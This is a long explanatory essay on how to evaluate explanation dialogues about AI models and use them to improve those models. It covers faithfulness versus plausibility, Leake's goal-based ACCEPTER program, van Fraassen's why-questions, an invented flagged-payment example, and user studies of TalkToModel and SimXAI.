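# Evaluating Explanation Dialogues and Using Their Results to Improve the Explained Model

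## What an explanation dialogue is and what can be judged in it

An explanation dialogue is a conversation in which a person questions a system about why an AI model behaves as it does. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most of the field's methods produce a single explanation. A dialogue lets the person ask further questions, which is much closer to how people explain things to one another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications and described explanation as partly a social process, in which the explainer transfers knowledge to a listener and chooses what to say based on what the listener already knows. He found that people seldom want the complete cause of an event. They want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and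 one or two causes are usually enough.

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. A person gives it the line "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", and it labels the line positive. The person asks a second program which words mattered most, and it lists "best" and "unpredictable". Asked for a valid opposite case, the program answers that replacing "best" with "worst" and "unpredictable" with "predictable" would make the label negative. So far the classifier seems to read reviews much as a person would. But when the person asks what would happen if the critic had written "finest" instead of "best", the label also becomes negative.

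*Mediators* (Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller, 2022) gives the review line and these answers as examples; the conversation that joins them is fictional. The classifier is the explained model, the second program is the explainer, and the person is the explainee. A language model can also act as its own explainer by answering questions about its output. The list of important words is a feature attribution, an explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. The swap to "worst" and "predictable" is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change to the input would change the prediction. The change involving "finest" ought to make no difference, so the answer about it suggests that the classifier depends on one particular word more than on praise in general, which the person learned only by asking again.

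### From question to correction

*Mediators* is a position paper, with a design and no working system. Its name for the explainer is a Mediator, and the design has six steps:

1. The explainee gives the model an input.
2. The model returns a prediction.
3. The Mediator generates explanations of that prediction.
4. The Mediator discusses them with the explainee.
5. The explainee acts on the explanation and asks follow-up questions. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the explainee is satisfied.
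6. The dialogue serves as corrective feedback, from which the model can improve.

Feldhus and colleagues want to use all user feedback as a training signal, and they name three uses for it. First, it could train the explained model. For example, the discovery about "finest" could be turned into a few new training reviews that use the word to praise a film. Second, it could train the explanation generator, which might learn to offer the synonym test earlier. Third, it could update the user model, a running record of what the explainee knows and what the dialogue has covered, so that the Mediator does not repeat itself.

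Editing or retraining a model in response to an explanation dialogue is costly and may spoil the conversation for the user. Users also have misconceptions and biases, and a model that learns from those may get worse. For example, an explainee who thinks "unpredictable" is an insult might complain that a classifier labeled a review containing the word as positive. If the developers took the complaint at face value, they would teach the classifier to mislabel a review that it now labels correctly.

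Some complaints are too incomplete to use. The paper's examples are "The model made a mistake" and "This explanation is wrong". The second could mean that the explanation misdescribes the classifier, in which case the explainer needs repair, or that the explanation is accurate but the classifier reasons badly, in which case the explainer works and the classifier is at fault. A developer who cannot tell which the user meant does not know what to retrain.

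A year later, in *InterroLang*, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a working dialogue system for three tasks: classifying turns in a conversation, answering yes/no questions, and detecting hate speech. They collected users' ratings but acknowledged in their conclusion that the system still lacked an automated feedback loop to improve the models, so step 6 remained unimplemented.

### Four things to judge

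If the conversation about the comedy goes badly, the fault can lie in the explanation method, the conversational layer, what the explainee understood, or the decision the explainee then made. These are different things to judge, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

The explanation method is the procedure that computes the attribution or searches for the counterfactual. If it highlights "best" and "unpredictable" when the classifier relied on "comedy", the method has failed, even if the dialogue is pleasant. In the InterroLang system, the counterfactual generator often failed to find an edit that flipped the label, and on average users marked only 27% of the counterfactual answers as helpful.

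The conversational layer interprets the question, calls a method and words the answer. If a person asks about "finest" and gets the original attribution again, this layer has failed, even if the attribution is accurate. Feldhus, Wang and colleagues scored this layer separately. Their best parser turned between 79% and 84% of participants' questions into exactly the right command, depending on the task. The parser was a small model even for 2023, and larger ones may well do better. But interpreting questions accurately does not improve a poor attribution.

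The explainee's understanding is what the person believes about the model after the dialogue. Someone might hear all the answers about the comedy and wrongly conclude that "finest" is the only word of praise the classifier misreads. One common test of understanding is simulatability, which measures how well people can predict the model's output after seeing an explanation.

The decision a person makes after the dialogue can also be judged. An editor who uses the classifier to sort reviews has to accept its label or overrule it, and understanding the classifier does not determine which they will do. They may know about its weakness and still accept its labels because a deadline is close. What an explanation needs to supply also depends on its purpose. The editor wants to know whether to trust this one label, while a developer wants to know what to fix.

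### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the explained model does, and its plausibility is how convincing it is to the explainee. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

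The film review shows that how plausible an explanation sounds doesn't establish whether it is true of the classifier. *Mediators* includes a sample answer of the kind a language model might write to justify the positive label: "Unpredictable comedies are funny." It reads well but gives no assurance that the classifier used any such reasoning. The statement that "finest" turns the label negative sounds absurd, but it is true of the classifier.

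Users can easily prefer the first sort. Of the explanation types in InterroLang, the ten students who rated the answers liked free-text justifications best on average. A separate language model, not the explained classifier, wrote these justifications from the input and the predicted label.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. One alternative is erasure. A tester deletes the words that an attribution ranks highest and expects the prediction to change, or deletes the lowest-ranking words and expects it to stay the same. In the comedy example, the tester would remove "best" and "unpredictable" and run the classifier again.

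Erasure, however, assumes that each word contributes independently of the others, which is false in a review that contains "not the best". Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption. They also doubt that any explanation can be strictly faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and so loses information, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree instead. How to measure faithfulness remains an open problem. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers still rely on proxies that make different assumptions, and that the results can vary across tasks and models.

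Checking whether explanations help people do their jobs cannot replace these judgments, because an explanation can be useful without describing the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the odd ones, and make better decisions, even though the highlights are worthless as an account of the model's reasoning. This matters for step 6, because anyone who tried to correct the model by telling it to stop relying on the highlighted words would be correcting a problem it never had.

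### Testing with people and without

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by whether people take part and how realistic the task is.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For the classifier, editors would sort actual reviews using the explainer, and the experimenter would count their mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. This level gives the strongest evidence because it tests the system on the task it was built for, but it takes a lot of experts' time.

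Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the classifier's label for a review, or say what change to the review would flip that label. Choosing between explanations measures preference, while the other two tasks test understanding.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as how few words an explanation uses or how well it performs in erasure tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this fits best once experiments with people have validated that type of explanation, though they also allow it for immature methods and for cases where a human study would be unethical. They list matching proxies to applications as an open problem.

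In practice, researchers seldom reach the two levels that involve people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a title or abstract with phrases such as "user evaluation", and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations with people. That figure may be too low, because the search would miss any study whose abstract described its participants in other words. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 conference papers in which one in five had evaluated with users, but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Reporting was also incomplete in some of the 128 papers, 13 of which did not give the number of participants.

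### What satisfaction questionnaires measure

When researchers do involve people, they often ask whether the explanation was satisfying. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they sufficiently understand the system. After working with the system, users rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with seven statements, for instance that the explanation has sufficient detail, seems complete or is useful for their goals. A very similar checklist measures the "goodness" of explanations, but its respondents are researchers who did not build the system and who judge the explanation outside any particular use. Because satisfaction is defined by how well users feel they understand, people can report it even when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed, as *Measures for explainable AI* warns.

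Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, show that people can be similarly satisfied with explanations that differ in how much they teach. They asked 189 people to choose the best ages for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. During practice, a third of the participants got no explanations, a third got "placebic" ones, which sounded explanatory but added nothing new, and a third got usable reasons, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without help. The average error per choice was 2.52 years after usable reasons, 3.05 after placebic explanations and 2.87 after none. Yet the two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the system, to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

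The equivalence was only just significant (p = 0.048). Compared with no explanation, usable reasons significantly raised participants' bonus pay, but the difference in error was not significant (p = 0.07). The explanations were also fixed texts that the researchers wrote, so participants could not ask follow-up questions. The ratings did carry some information, since participants who did better on the test also rated the explanations as more helpful. But the satisfaction scores did not distinguish real reasons from empty ones, which is what an evaluator would want them to do.

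This is awkward for a loop that continues until the explainee is satisfied. A person can be satisfied without having learned anything about the classifier, and will then have few corrections to offer. The two questions to answer are therefore how to tell whether an explanation dialogue succeeded, given that success depends on the domain and on what the person wants the explanation for, and whether developers can use what the dialogue reveals to correct the explained model.

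## Judging an explanation by its purpose: Leake's ACCEPTER program

An editor who has to trust one label and a developer who has to fix a classifier can need different things from the same explanation. Leake (1991), in *Goal-based Explanation Evaluation*, developed this idea into a theory and a working program. In one of his examples, a company goes bankrupt because of bad management and high local taxes, either of which would have been enough, so each is a valid explanation. A local politician who wants to prevent the next bankruptcy can use only the tax explanation, since a government can lower taxes but does not choose a company's managers. The management explanation is more useful to a shareholder in a company in a low-tax state.

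AI researchers at the time mostly judged explanations by criteria that ignored who was asking, such as a preference for short chains of reasoning. Leake pointed out that these criteria are meant to find the explanation most likely to be valid, so they cannot be used to choose between two valid ones. No explanation could give the politician and the shareholder every cause, because any bankruptcy also depends on rival products, consumer demand, the company's cash reserves, the bankruptcy laws and countless other things. An explanation has to leave out nearly all of these, and which ones it should include depends on what the person wants to do next.

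### Nine purposes

Leake uses one example to show how much the purposes of explanations can differ. The managers of a struggling company announce that there will be no layoffs, and a week later there are rumors that they will lay off 20% of the workforce. Leake describes nine purposes people might have in explaining this, and gives an explanation that would serve each one.

| Purpose | Who might have it | An explanation that serves it |
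|---|---|---|
| Connect the event to things one already believes | Someone who heard the announcement and doubts the rumor | A newspaper found a company memo with a timetable for the layoffs |
| Connect the event to something one did not expect | The same person, who wants to avoid the same mistake | The manager seemed trustworthy but was dishonest |
| Find predictors | A worker who wants a new job in hand before the next layoffs | The falling stock price forced the company to cut costs |
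| Find repair points | A politician who wants to end these layoffs | Taxes are too high |
| Clarify the situation in order to choose a response | A laid-off worker who could wait or look elsewhere | The cause is foreign competition, which will last |
| Find controllable causes | A worker who still has a job and wants to keep it | Without a union, the workers got a contract with no job security |
| Find who contributed | The manager who ordered the layoffs and wants to deflect blame | An outside expert shaped the decision |
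| Find motivations | The owner of another factory, who wants to learn from the decision | The managers' priorities favored layoffs over more advertising |
| Derive the event from a theory | A consultant with a theory about demographic trends | The trends in the theory led to these layoffs |

According to Leake, none of his sample explanations is sufficient for any purpose except its own. Even purposes that sound alike, such as preventing an event and repairing it, can require finding different causes. For example, a new union might prevent the next round of layoffs, but it is unlikely to make the company rehire workers it has already laid off. Leake does not claim that his list of purposes is complete. *Task-Based Criteria for Judging Explanations*, a related paper on the same program, lists eight classes of reasons for explaining, so the exact number matters little.

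The purposes have overlapping requirements, so Leake could check them with a small set of shared tests. An explanation used for prediction must name causes that make the event likely, occur early enough to give warning, depart from what is normal, and can be discovered. For repair, the cause must have produced the fault, be something the person can fix, and be likely to produce the fault again if left alone. It must also be independent of earlier causes. If a bad power supply burned out a television's fuse, replacing only the fuse is pointless. Prevention requires a cause that the person can block, and often also requires enough warning to block it in time. Blame depends on whether someone could have foreseen and prevented the outcome, or did something that was wrong in itself.

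### How ACCEPTER reached a verdict

ACCEPTER processed about 20 simple stories, including one about the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. When an event conflicted with the program's stored expectations, it listed possible explanations from its memory. The user chose one and entered a purpose. ACCEPTER then checked whether some of the causes in the explanation passed the tests for that purpose.

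In one run, the explanation was that cold weather had made the seals of a booster rocket brittle, so that the booster exploded after the launch and destroyed the shuttle. The purpose was to let an astronaut prevent another explosion. The program took four steps:

1. It checked whether the launch had caused the explosion. Every link passed, from launch to ignition, to high pressure in the booster, to the explosion of the booster and then of the shuttle. Stopping the launch would therefore have stopped the explosion.
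2. It checked whether an astronaut could stop a launch. Astronauts control none of the objects that a launch needs, but their role is voluntary, so they can refuse to fly.
3. It worked out how much warning an astronaut would need. Adding up the delays along the chain put the launch minutes before the explosion, so a warning sign had to appear at least that early.
4. It looked for such a sign in the explanation. The launch itself was no use, because launches are routine. The cold seals passed, because they were unusual, occurred early enough, made an explosion likely and were possible to know about.

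ACCEPTER accepted the explanation because an astronaut who knows it can refuse to fly on cold days. Another explanation, that the booster burned through and flames reached the main fuel tank, would be just as valid. But as Leake notes, someone who waits for that sign will see it too late to abort the launch.

The program could also accept an explanation for one purpose and reject it for another. In a story about the recall of a defective car, it accepted "the manufacturer has bad quality control" for predicting defects. For repair, it rejected that explanation as insufficient and accepted one that named the failed part. The verdict also depended on how much effort a person would put into detecting a cause. One explanation for the sudden death of a racehorse named Swale combined a race with a heart defect. Nobody can see a heart defect by watching a horse, so the program rejected this explanation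 for predicting other deaths if the user required observable causes. It accepted the explanation if an owner was willing to have a vet do an electrocardiogram.

These runs illustrate the theory but do little to test it. ACCEPTER treated a link as predictive because its stored rules already marked it that way, and the user supplied the purpose. Leake reports no comparison between the program's evaluations and people's, and no check on whether accepted explanations helped the people who received them act better.

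Judging explanations by their usefulness is also dangerous because a false one may be the most useful. Leake describes a film scene in which a used-car salesman's car dies during a test drive. The salesman tells the buyer that he must have put in expensive gas, which the car hates. He knows this is untrue, but it serves his purpose better than the truth. ACCEPTER separately checked plausibility against the program's own beliefs. It flagged the explanation that Russia had sabotaged Challenger, because Russia would not risk such a confrontation with the United States. If the user substituted Libya, the program rated the explanation as more reasonable. Challenger's seals were actually at fault, so plausibility of this kind is a poor substitute for truth.

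### Does context make any answer acceptable?

A decade earlier, van Fraassen had given a philosophical account of why explanations depend on context in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argues that the wording alone does not settle what the question means. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" might mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer only to the second question.

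Context also determines what kind of reason the person wants. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The answer sounds impudent if the father wanted to hear something like "we are expecting company". But if the two are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, it is what he needs to know.

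Van Fraassen writes a why-question as a triple, Q = (P, X, R):

- P is the topic, the fact in need of explanation.
- X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P.
- R is the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts.

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true only if P and A are true and the other alternatives in X are false. A must also bear relation R to the topic and its alternatives. When the alternatives are other fruits, "because Adam was hungry" fails this last condition, even if he was hungry.

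Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected, in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987), that if nothing limits R, almost anything can explain almost anything. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) describes Kitcher and Salmon's example. The topic is that John F. Kennedy died on November 22, 1963, the alternatives are his death on other days of that year, and R is astrological influence. A true description of the positions of the stars and planets would then count as an answer to why he died on that day.

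Lloyd and Anderson reply that this misreads the account, because van Fraassen does limit R. He says that only scientifically relevant factors can be explanatory, and that context then selects among them. Astrology is not accepted science, so he can reject the question about Kennedy without considering any answer to it. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, also concludes that the objection misunderstands the role of context.

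The reply answers the charge that anything can count as an explanation, but it makes the account depend heavily on accepted science. Lloyd and Anderson acknowledge that, on this account, people with no scientific grounds for ruling out astrology should not reject the question. Kitcher and Salmon wanted relevance to be more objective than that. This problem matters less for explanation dialogues because the explained model can be tested. If an explainer claims that an unfamiliar phone raised a payment's fraud score, someone can change that input and run the model again. Such tests have weaknesses, as erasure does, but their results do not depend on what the person asking finds relevant.

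### One flagged payment and four people

Suppose that a bank's model gives each card payment a fraud score between 0 and 1, and that the bank holds any payment with a score above 0.80. One night it holds a $640 payment to an electronics shop. The customer, Ana, questions an explainer about it. (The bank, the dialogue and the numbers are invented.)

Ana asks why the bank held her payment. The explainer answers that an unrecognized phone raised the score most, followed by the large amount. She asks what would have let the payment through, and learns that it would have scored only 0.58 from a recognized phone. When she asks how often such payments turn out to be fraud, the explainer replies that 30 of the last 200 payments with the same two warning signs were fraudulent. She asks what rule the bank applied, and the explainer gives her the model's version, the payment's score of 0.91 and the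 limit of 0.80. Finally, Ana objects that she used the same phone as always. The explainer checks the record and finds that the phone field was blank, which the model treats as an unrecognized phone.

Now suppose three other people read the dialogue. A fraud analyst has a few minutes to decide whether to release the payment. A developer wants to know what to fix. An auditor wants to know whether the bank followed its rules and met any legal duty to explain its decisions. Ana just wants her payment to go through. In the table, 2 means an answer supplies what the person needs, 1 means it helps a little, and 0 means it does not help. Each score reflects how the answer looked when the explainer gave it.

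| Answer | Ana | Analyst | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unrecognized phone and the amount raised the score | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A recognized phone would have let the payment through | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30 of 200 similar payments were fraud | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model version, score and limit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The phone field was blank | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The answer about a recognized phone seems best for Ana because it gives her something to do. It doesn't help the analyst, who needs to know whether this payment is fraud, not how it could have scored lower. The analyst can use the figure of 30 in 200 to judge how suspicious to be, but Ana doesn't need it because she already knows whether she made the payment. The blank field gives the developer a specific fault to fix. The auditor would want to know how many other payments had the same fault.

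In van Fraassen's terms, the four people's questions share a topic but differ in their contrast. Ana wants to know why the bank held her payment instead of letting it through. The analyst compares fraud with an unusual but honest purchase. The developer wants to know why the score was high when it should have been low, and the auditor wants to know why the bank held this payment and not others like it.

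Some criteria are the same in all four columns. Each answer must be true of the model. If a tester reran the payment with a recognized phone and it scored 0.85, the claim that it would have gone through would be false for everyone, including Ana, even though she liked that answer. The answers must also describe the version of the model that scored this payment, and they must not contradict one another.

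The facts in the payment record also have to be right. The explainer's first answer was faithful, because the model did rely most on the phone field. But the phone was not new, so an explainer that gave only that answer would have described the model accurately while repeating an error in the data.

People differ in the contrast they have in mind, the causes they can do something about, how soon they need the answer and how much detail they need. Ana only needs to know that the score was over the limit, while the auditor needs both numbers. Leake's tests for repair, prevention and warning time pick out differences like these. The bank should not always serve the purpose of the person asking, however. If "Ana" were a thief with her card details, the answer about a recognized phone would be just as useful, and the bank would have good reason to withhold it.

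### When the purpose changes during the conversation

After Ana learns about the blank field, the answer about a recognized phone is useless to her, because she had already used her usual phone. She cannot fill in the field herself, so she now wants someone at the bank to correct the error and needs to know who is responsible for it. The explanation about the blank field scored only 1 when her purpose was to get the payment through, but it is now the most useful thing she has heard.

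Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that evaluations of explainable AI are badly suited to conversations, where people's needs shift from turn to turn. Evaluators usually present an explanation in isolation and measure how people respond. But during a conversation, someone may start out curious and become frustrated, or may seem to understand and reveal three turns later that they want more. The same explanation can also affect someone differently after a frustrating exchange. They therefore want evaluators to consider whether an explanation was appropriate, including in its timing and tone, as well as accurate.

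They illustrate this with three scenarios. Margaret, who is 72, uses a health app that suggests she discuss something with her doctor. She asks why, and the app replies with a list of accurate clinical figures. She reads the list twice but does not mention it at her next appointment. Kimi, a student, gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times, and each time an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation. She is misreading which term to isolate, and the explanation does not address that. David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it cites his earlier remarks about traveling with a child. He is satisfied, although he cannot tell whether those remarks affected the recommendation or the assistant made up the connection afterwards.

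Mathur and Desai call their paper a provocation. It contains no experiment, so it does not show how often such failures happen or how much timing and tone contribute to them. Nobody's purpose changes in the three scenarios. Margaret still wants to know what worried the app, and Kimi still wants to solve the problem, but their understanding and their willingness to go on change. An evaluator can allow for these changes while keeping the purpose fixed, by scoring the whole exchange instead of each answer separately. The third explanation Kimi receives would then score lower than the first, even though the words are the same, because she had already received it twice without being helped. Ana's case is harder because her purpose changes.

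Tone is probably best judged by its effects. Mathur and Desai suggest that evaluators could use measures such as likeability and empathy, but David likes an explanation that may be false, so these measures share the weakness of satisfaction ratings. For Margaret, a better test is whether she raises the matter with her doctor.

### Fixing the purpose before the evaluation

The purpose is best fixed in advance, because judges who choose one after reading a dialogue can find some purpose that almost any true answer would serve. The objection that anything goes would then apply again. But fixing the purpose too rigidly loses much of the value of a conversation. Suppose an evaluator counts only whether Ana learns how to get her payment through. An explainer that ignored her objection and repeated the advice about a recognized phone would score almost as well as one that discovered the blank field,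 even though the blank field is what the bank most needs to know about if it wants to correct the model.

ACCEPTER does not resolve this, because the user has to enter the purpose. Leake acknowledges that one surprising event can give a person several purposes at once, and he leaves how purposes arise to future research. But his theory keeps the purposes separate from the tests, so an evaluator can list possible purposes and the tests for each before the study, without deciding which purpose any particular person will have. In Ana's case, the judges would score the answers before her objection on whether they helped her get the payment through, and the answers after it on whether they helped her get the error corrected.

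A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* supports this approach. According to the note, something that seems relative to context can sometimes stop being so once we state how it depends on context. For the flagged payment, "Is this a good explanation?" has no single answer until we name a purpose, as in "Does this tell Ana what she can do to get the payment through?"

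Someone still has to decide when a purpose has changed. Ana says almost outright that hers has, but Margaret's silence could mean that she has understood, given up or started to worry about something else. Evaluators could ask people at every turn what they want to know, but this would interrupt the conversation they are studying. They could instead have two judges mark the changes independently and report how often the judges agree.

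Comparing explainers also becomes harder, because two people who begin with the same question may end up with different purposes, and averaging their scores would mix the results of different tests. In a controlled comparison, the evaluator can therefore reasonably give everyone the same task and accept that the scores will leave out some of the dialogue's benefits, as long as they record unexpected discoveries separately. In an application-grounded study, users are free to change their purposes, and the scoring has to change with them.

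## Questioning a diabetes model and a heart disease model

People who use explanation methods at work often want to ask a follow-up question but have no way to do so. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 such people for half an hour each. Fourteen were doctors who also did research with models that diagnose disease, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All had used LIME and SHAP, two common methods of feature attribution. LIME fits a simple linear model to the explained model's behavior around one input, while SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the features. Only 11 understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood those of any other method.

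Nearly all of them found single explanations frustrating. They disliked being unable to hold a conversation about an explanation (25 of 26), being unable to follow up on it (24) and not knowing how accurate it was (24). One described worrying both about using a wrong explanation and about missing out on a right one. Twenty-four brought up dialogue before the interviewers did. They imagined questioning a model as they would question a colleague about a diagnosis, and most agreed on what they wanted from it:

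- no commands to learn (24 of 26)
- a statement of how accurate each explanation is (24)
- memory of earlier questions, so that they could follow up (23)
- answers in real time (21)
- automatic choice of the explanation method (17)

The interviews show demand for dialogue, but not that it would help, since the interviewees were describing a system they hoped for. A better conversational layer could meet most of their wishes, but not the one about accuracy.

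### From a question to a query

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that meets several of these wishes. TalkToModel answers questions about classifiers that take tabular data, such as a table with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. Its main example is a model that predicts diabetes from eight features, including glucose, age and body mass index (BMI). It answers a question in three steps:

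1. A language model translates the question into a query in a small formal language. "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3".
2. The program runs the query. Here it selects the patients over 35, computes feature attributions for them and keeps the top three features.
3. The program puts the results into a prewritten template and shows the text to the user.

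The formal language has two dozen operations, covering predictions, attributions, counterfactual explanations, the model's errors and summaries of the data. As the language model writes a query, the program blocks any word that would break the grammar. The program can therefore always parse the query, although it may not be what the user meant.

Two of the operations use earlier parts of the conversation. In a sample dialogue, the user asks about patients over 30 and learns that the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of them, and would predict it for 69.9% if their BMI were 10 points higher. The user asks how important BMI is for this group, and then which two features matter more "for these people". TalkToModel reuses the earlier filter and answers with glucose and the pedigree function, a score based on family history.

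To train the translator, Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates with blanks for things like feature names and numbers. Filling in the blanks from a new dataset produces 20,000 to 40,000 practice questions, each paired with its query. They tested the translator on questions that crowdworkers had reworded. The best version wrote exactly the right query for 76.8% of the diabetes questions, but only 51.2% when the question needed a combination of operations that was not in the training data.

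### Choosing which explanation to give

LIME and SHAP can rank the same features differently, and most of the interviewees did not want to choose between them. TalkToModel chooses by a test that resembles erasure, except that it nudges the important features instead of deleting them. The average change in the prediction is the "fudge score", and a higher score counts in a ranking's favor:

Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) Σ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

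- f(x) is the probability that the model gives for patient x.
- m marks the features to nudge, with a 1 for each of them and a 0 for the rest.
- εₙ is a small random change to every feature, and multiplying it by m (the symbol ⊙) leaves only the changes to the marked ones.
- N is the number of random changes, which is 10,000.

The program computes this score for the top feature alone, then for the top two, and so on through half of the features, and adds up the results. In an invented example that counts only two ranks, nudging glucose changes the probability by 0.060 on average, nudging age changes it by 0.010, and nudging both changes it by 0.065. An explanation that ranks glucose first scores 0.060 + 0.065 = 0.125, and one that ranks age first scores 0.010 + 0.065 = 0.075, so TalkToModel would give the user the first explanation.

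The system chooses among five candidate explanations, one from SHAP and four from different settings of LIME. Slack and colleagues checked its choices with two measures from a separate toolkit. On the diabetes data, perturbing the half of the features that the chosen explanations ranked highest moved the prediction by 0.107 on average, against 0.083 for the best single method. Perturbing the other half moved it by only 0.006, against 0.020. These results are evidence about faithfulness, which most work on explanation dialogues lacks. But the toolkit also measures how the prediction changes when features are perturbed, which favors a method that selects explanations by a similar test. The results also don't rule out that all five rankings are poor, including the best one.

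### The original user study

Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model with TalkToModel and five similar ones with explainerdashboard, a popular program that shows explanations in tabs and charts. For example, participants had to determine whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction, and how many people the model had wrongly predicted to have diabetes.

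The healthcare workers answered 86.2% of the questions with TalkToModel and got 91.8% of those right. With the dashboard they answered 74.7% and got 66.1% of those right. If unanswered questions count as mistakes, their accuracy was about 79% with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard.

Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient. To answer them in the dashboard, the workers had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features, whereas in TalkToModel they could just ask. Much of TalkToModel's benefit therefore came from making information easier to find.

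The machine-learning professionals correctly answered all the questions they completed with TalkToModel and 62.5% of those they completed with the dashboard. Yet only 53.8% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future. One wrote that they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds. That preference is reasonable for someone whose job is to find out what is wrong with a model, and a multiple-choice test of retrieval would not reveal it.

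### Replacing only the conversational layer

TalkToModel's translator dates from 2022, and language models have improved greatly since then. In *SIMXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked how much an explainer's performance depends on its translator. They replaced TalkToModel's conversational layer with their own and kept the same diabetes data, classifier and explanation methods.

The new layer, SimXAI, is a ready-made language model with 8 billion parameters that its developers had trained to call functions in other programs. It needs no grammar, templates or practice questions. It gets a written description of 11 functions, such as one that returns a prediction and one that suggests how to change an input to get a different label. For each question, it selects a function if one is needed and fills in the details from the question and the earlier conversation. If a detail is missing,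 it prompts the user for it. It then writes an answer based on the function's output.

A short exchange about one patient shows the difference. The user asked what the model would predict if glucose were 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel kept glucose at 50, set BMI to 105 and reported that the patient was likely to have diabetes. With SimXAI, the system set glucose to 105 and reported that diabetes was still unlikely. TalkToModel reported the model's prediction accurately, but for a patient with an implausible BMI that the user hadn't asked about.

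Nguyen and colleagues had 30 laypeople use both versions, in random order, to answer a total of nine questions about the data, individual predictions and hypothetical changes.

| Measure | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |
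| Average chat time | 7.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Participants who preferred it | 5 | 24 |

Participants marked 24 questions as unanswerable with each version, so the gain came from getting more answers right. The effect is large for a change to one component. It supports evaluating the conversational layer separately, because the same explanations were far less useful when delivered through a weaker layer.

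TalkToModel also looks much worse here than it did in 2022, when healthcare workers using it got 91.8% of their answers right. The participants differed, but the difference in questions probably matters more. In the original study, each question was self-contained and named its patient or group. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included follow-ups such as "How about this patient's BMI value?", which TalkToModel handles badly. Someone who asks one complete question at a time might see a much smaller difference between TalkToModel and SimXAI. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of SimXAI's design from that of its newer and larger language model.

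The participants noticed the difference in quality but underestimated it. They rated the accuracy of TalkToModel's responses at 3.63 out of 5, above the midpoint of the scale, although about 40% of the answers they gave with its help were wrong.

### Testing the parts of the conversation

Nguyen and colleagues also tested three of the layer's abilities separately: choosing the right function for a question (parsing), keeping what the function returned and adding nothing unsupported (fidelity to tool output), and drawing correctly on earlier turns to answer a follow-up (use of context). People judged the answers, though the researchers also tried a language model as a judge.

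| Test | Test material | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing a single question | 462 questions | 86% |
| Parsing in short conversations | 26 questions | 88% |
| Parsing in long conversations | 40 questions about a sentiment model | 92.5% |
| | 31 questions about a heart-rate model | 96% |
| Fidelity to tool output | Questions about the sentiment model | 93.6% |
| | Questions about the heart-rate model | 91.5% |
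| Use of context | Follow-ups about the sentiment model | 90.9% |
| | Follow-ups about the heart-rate model | 94.7% |

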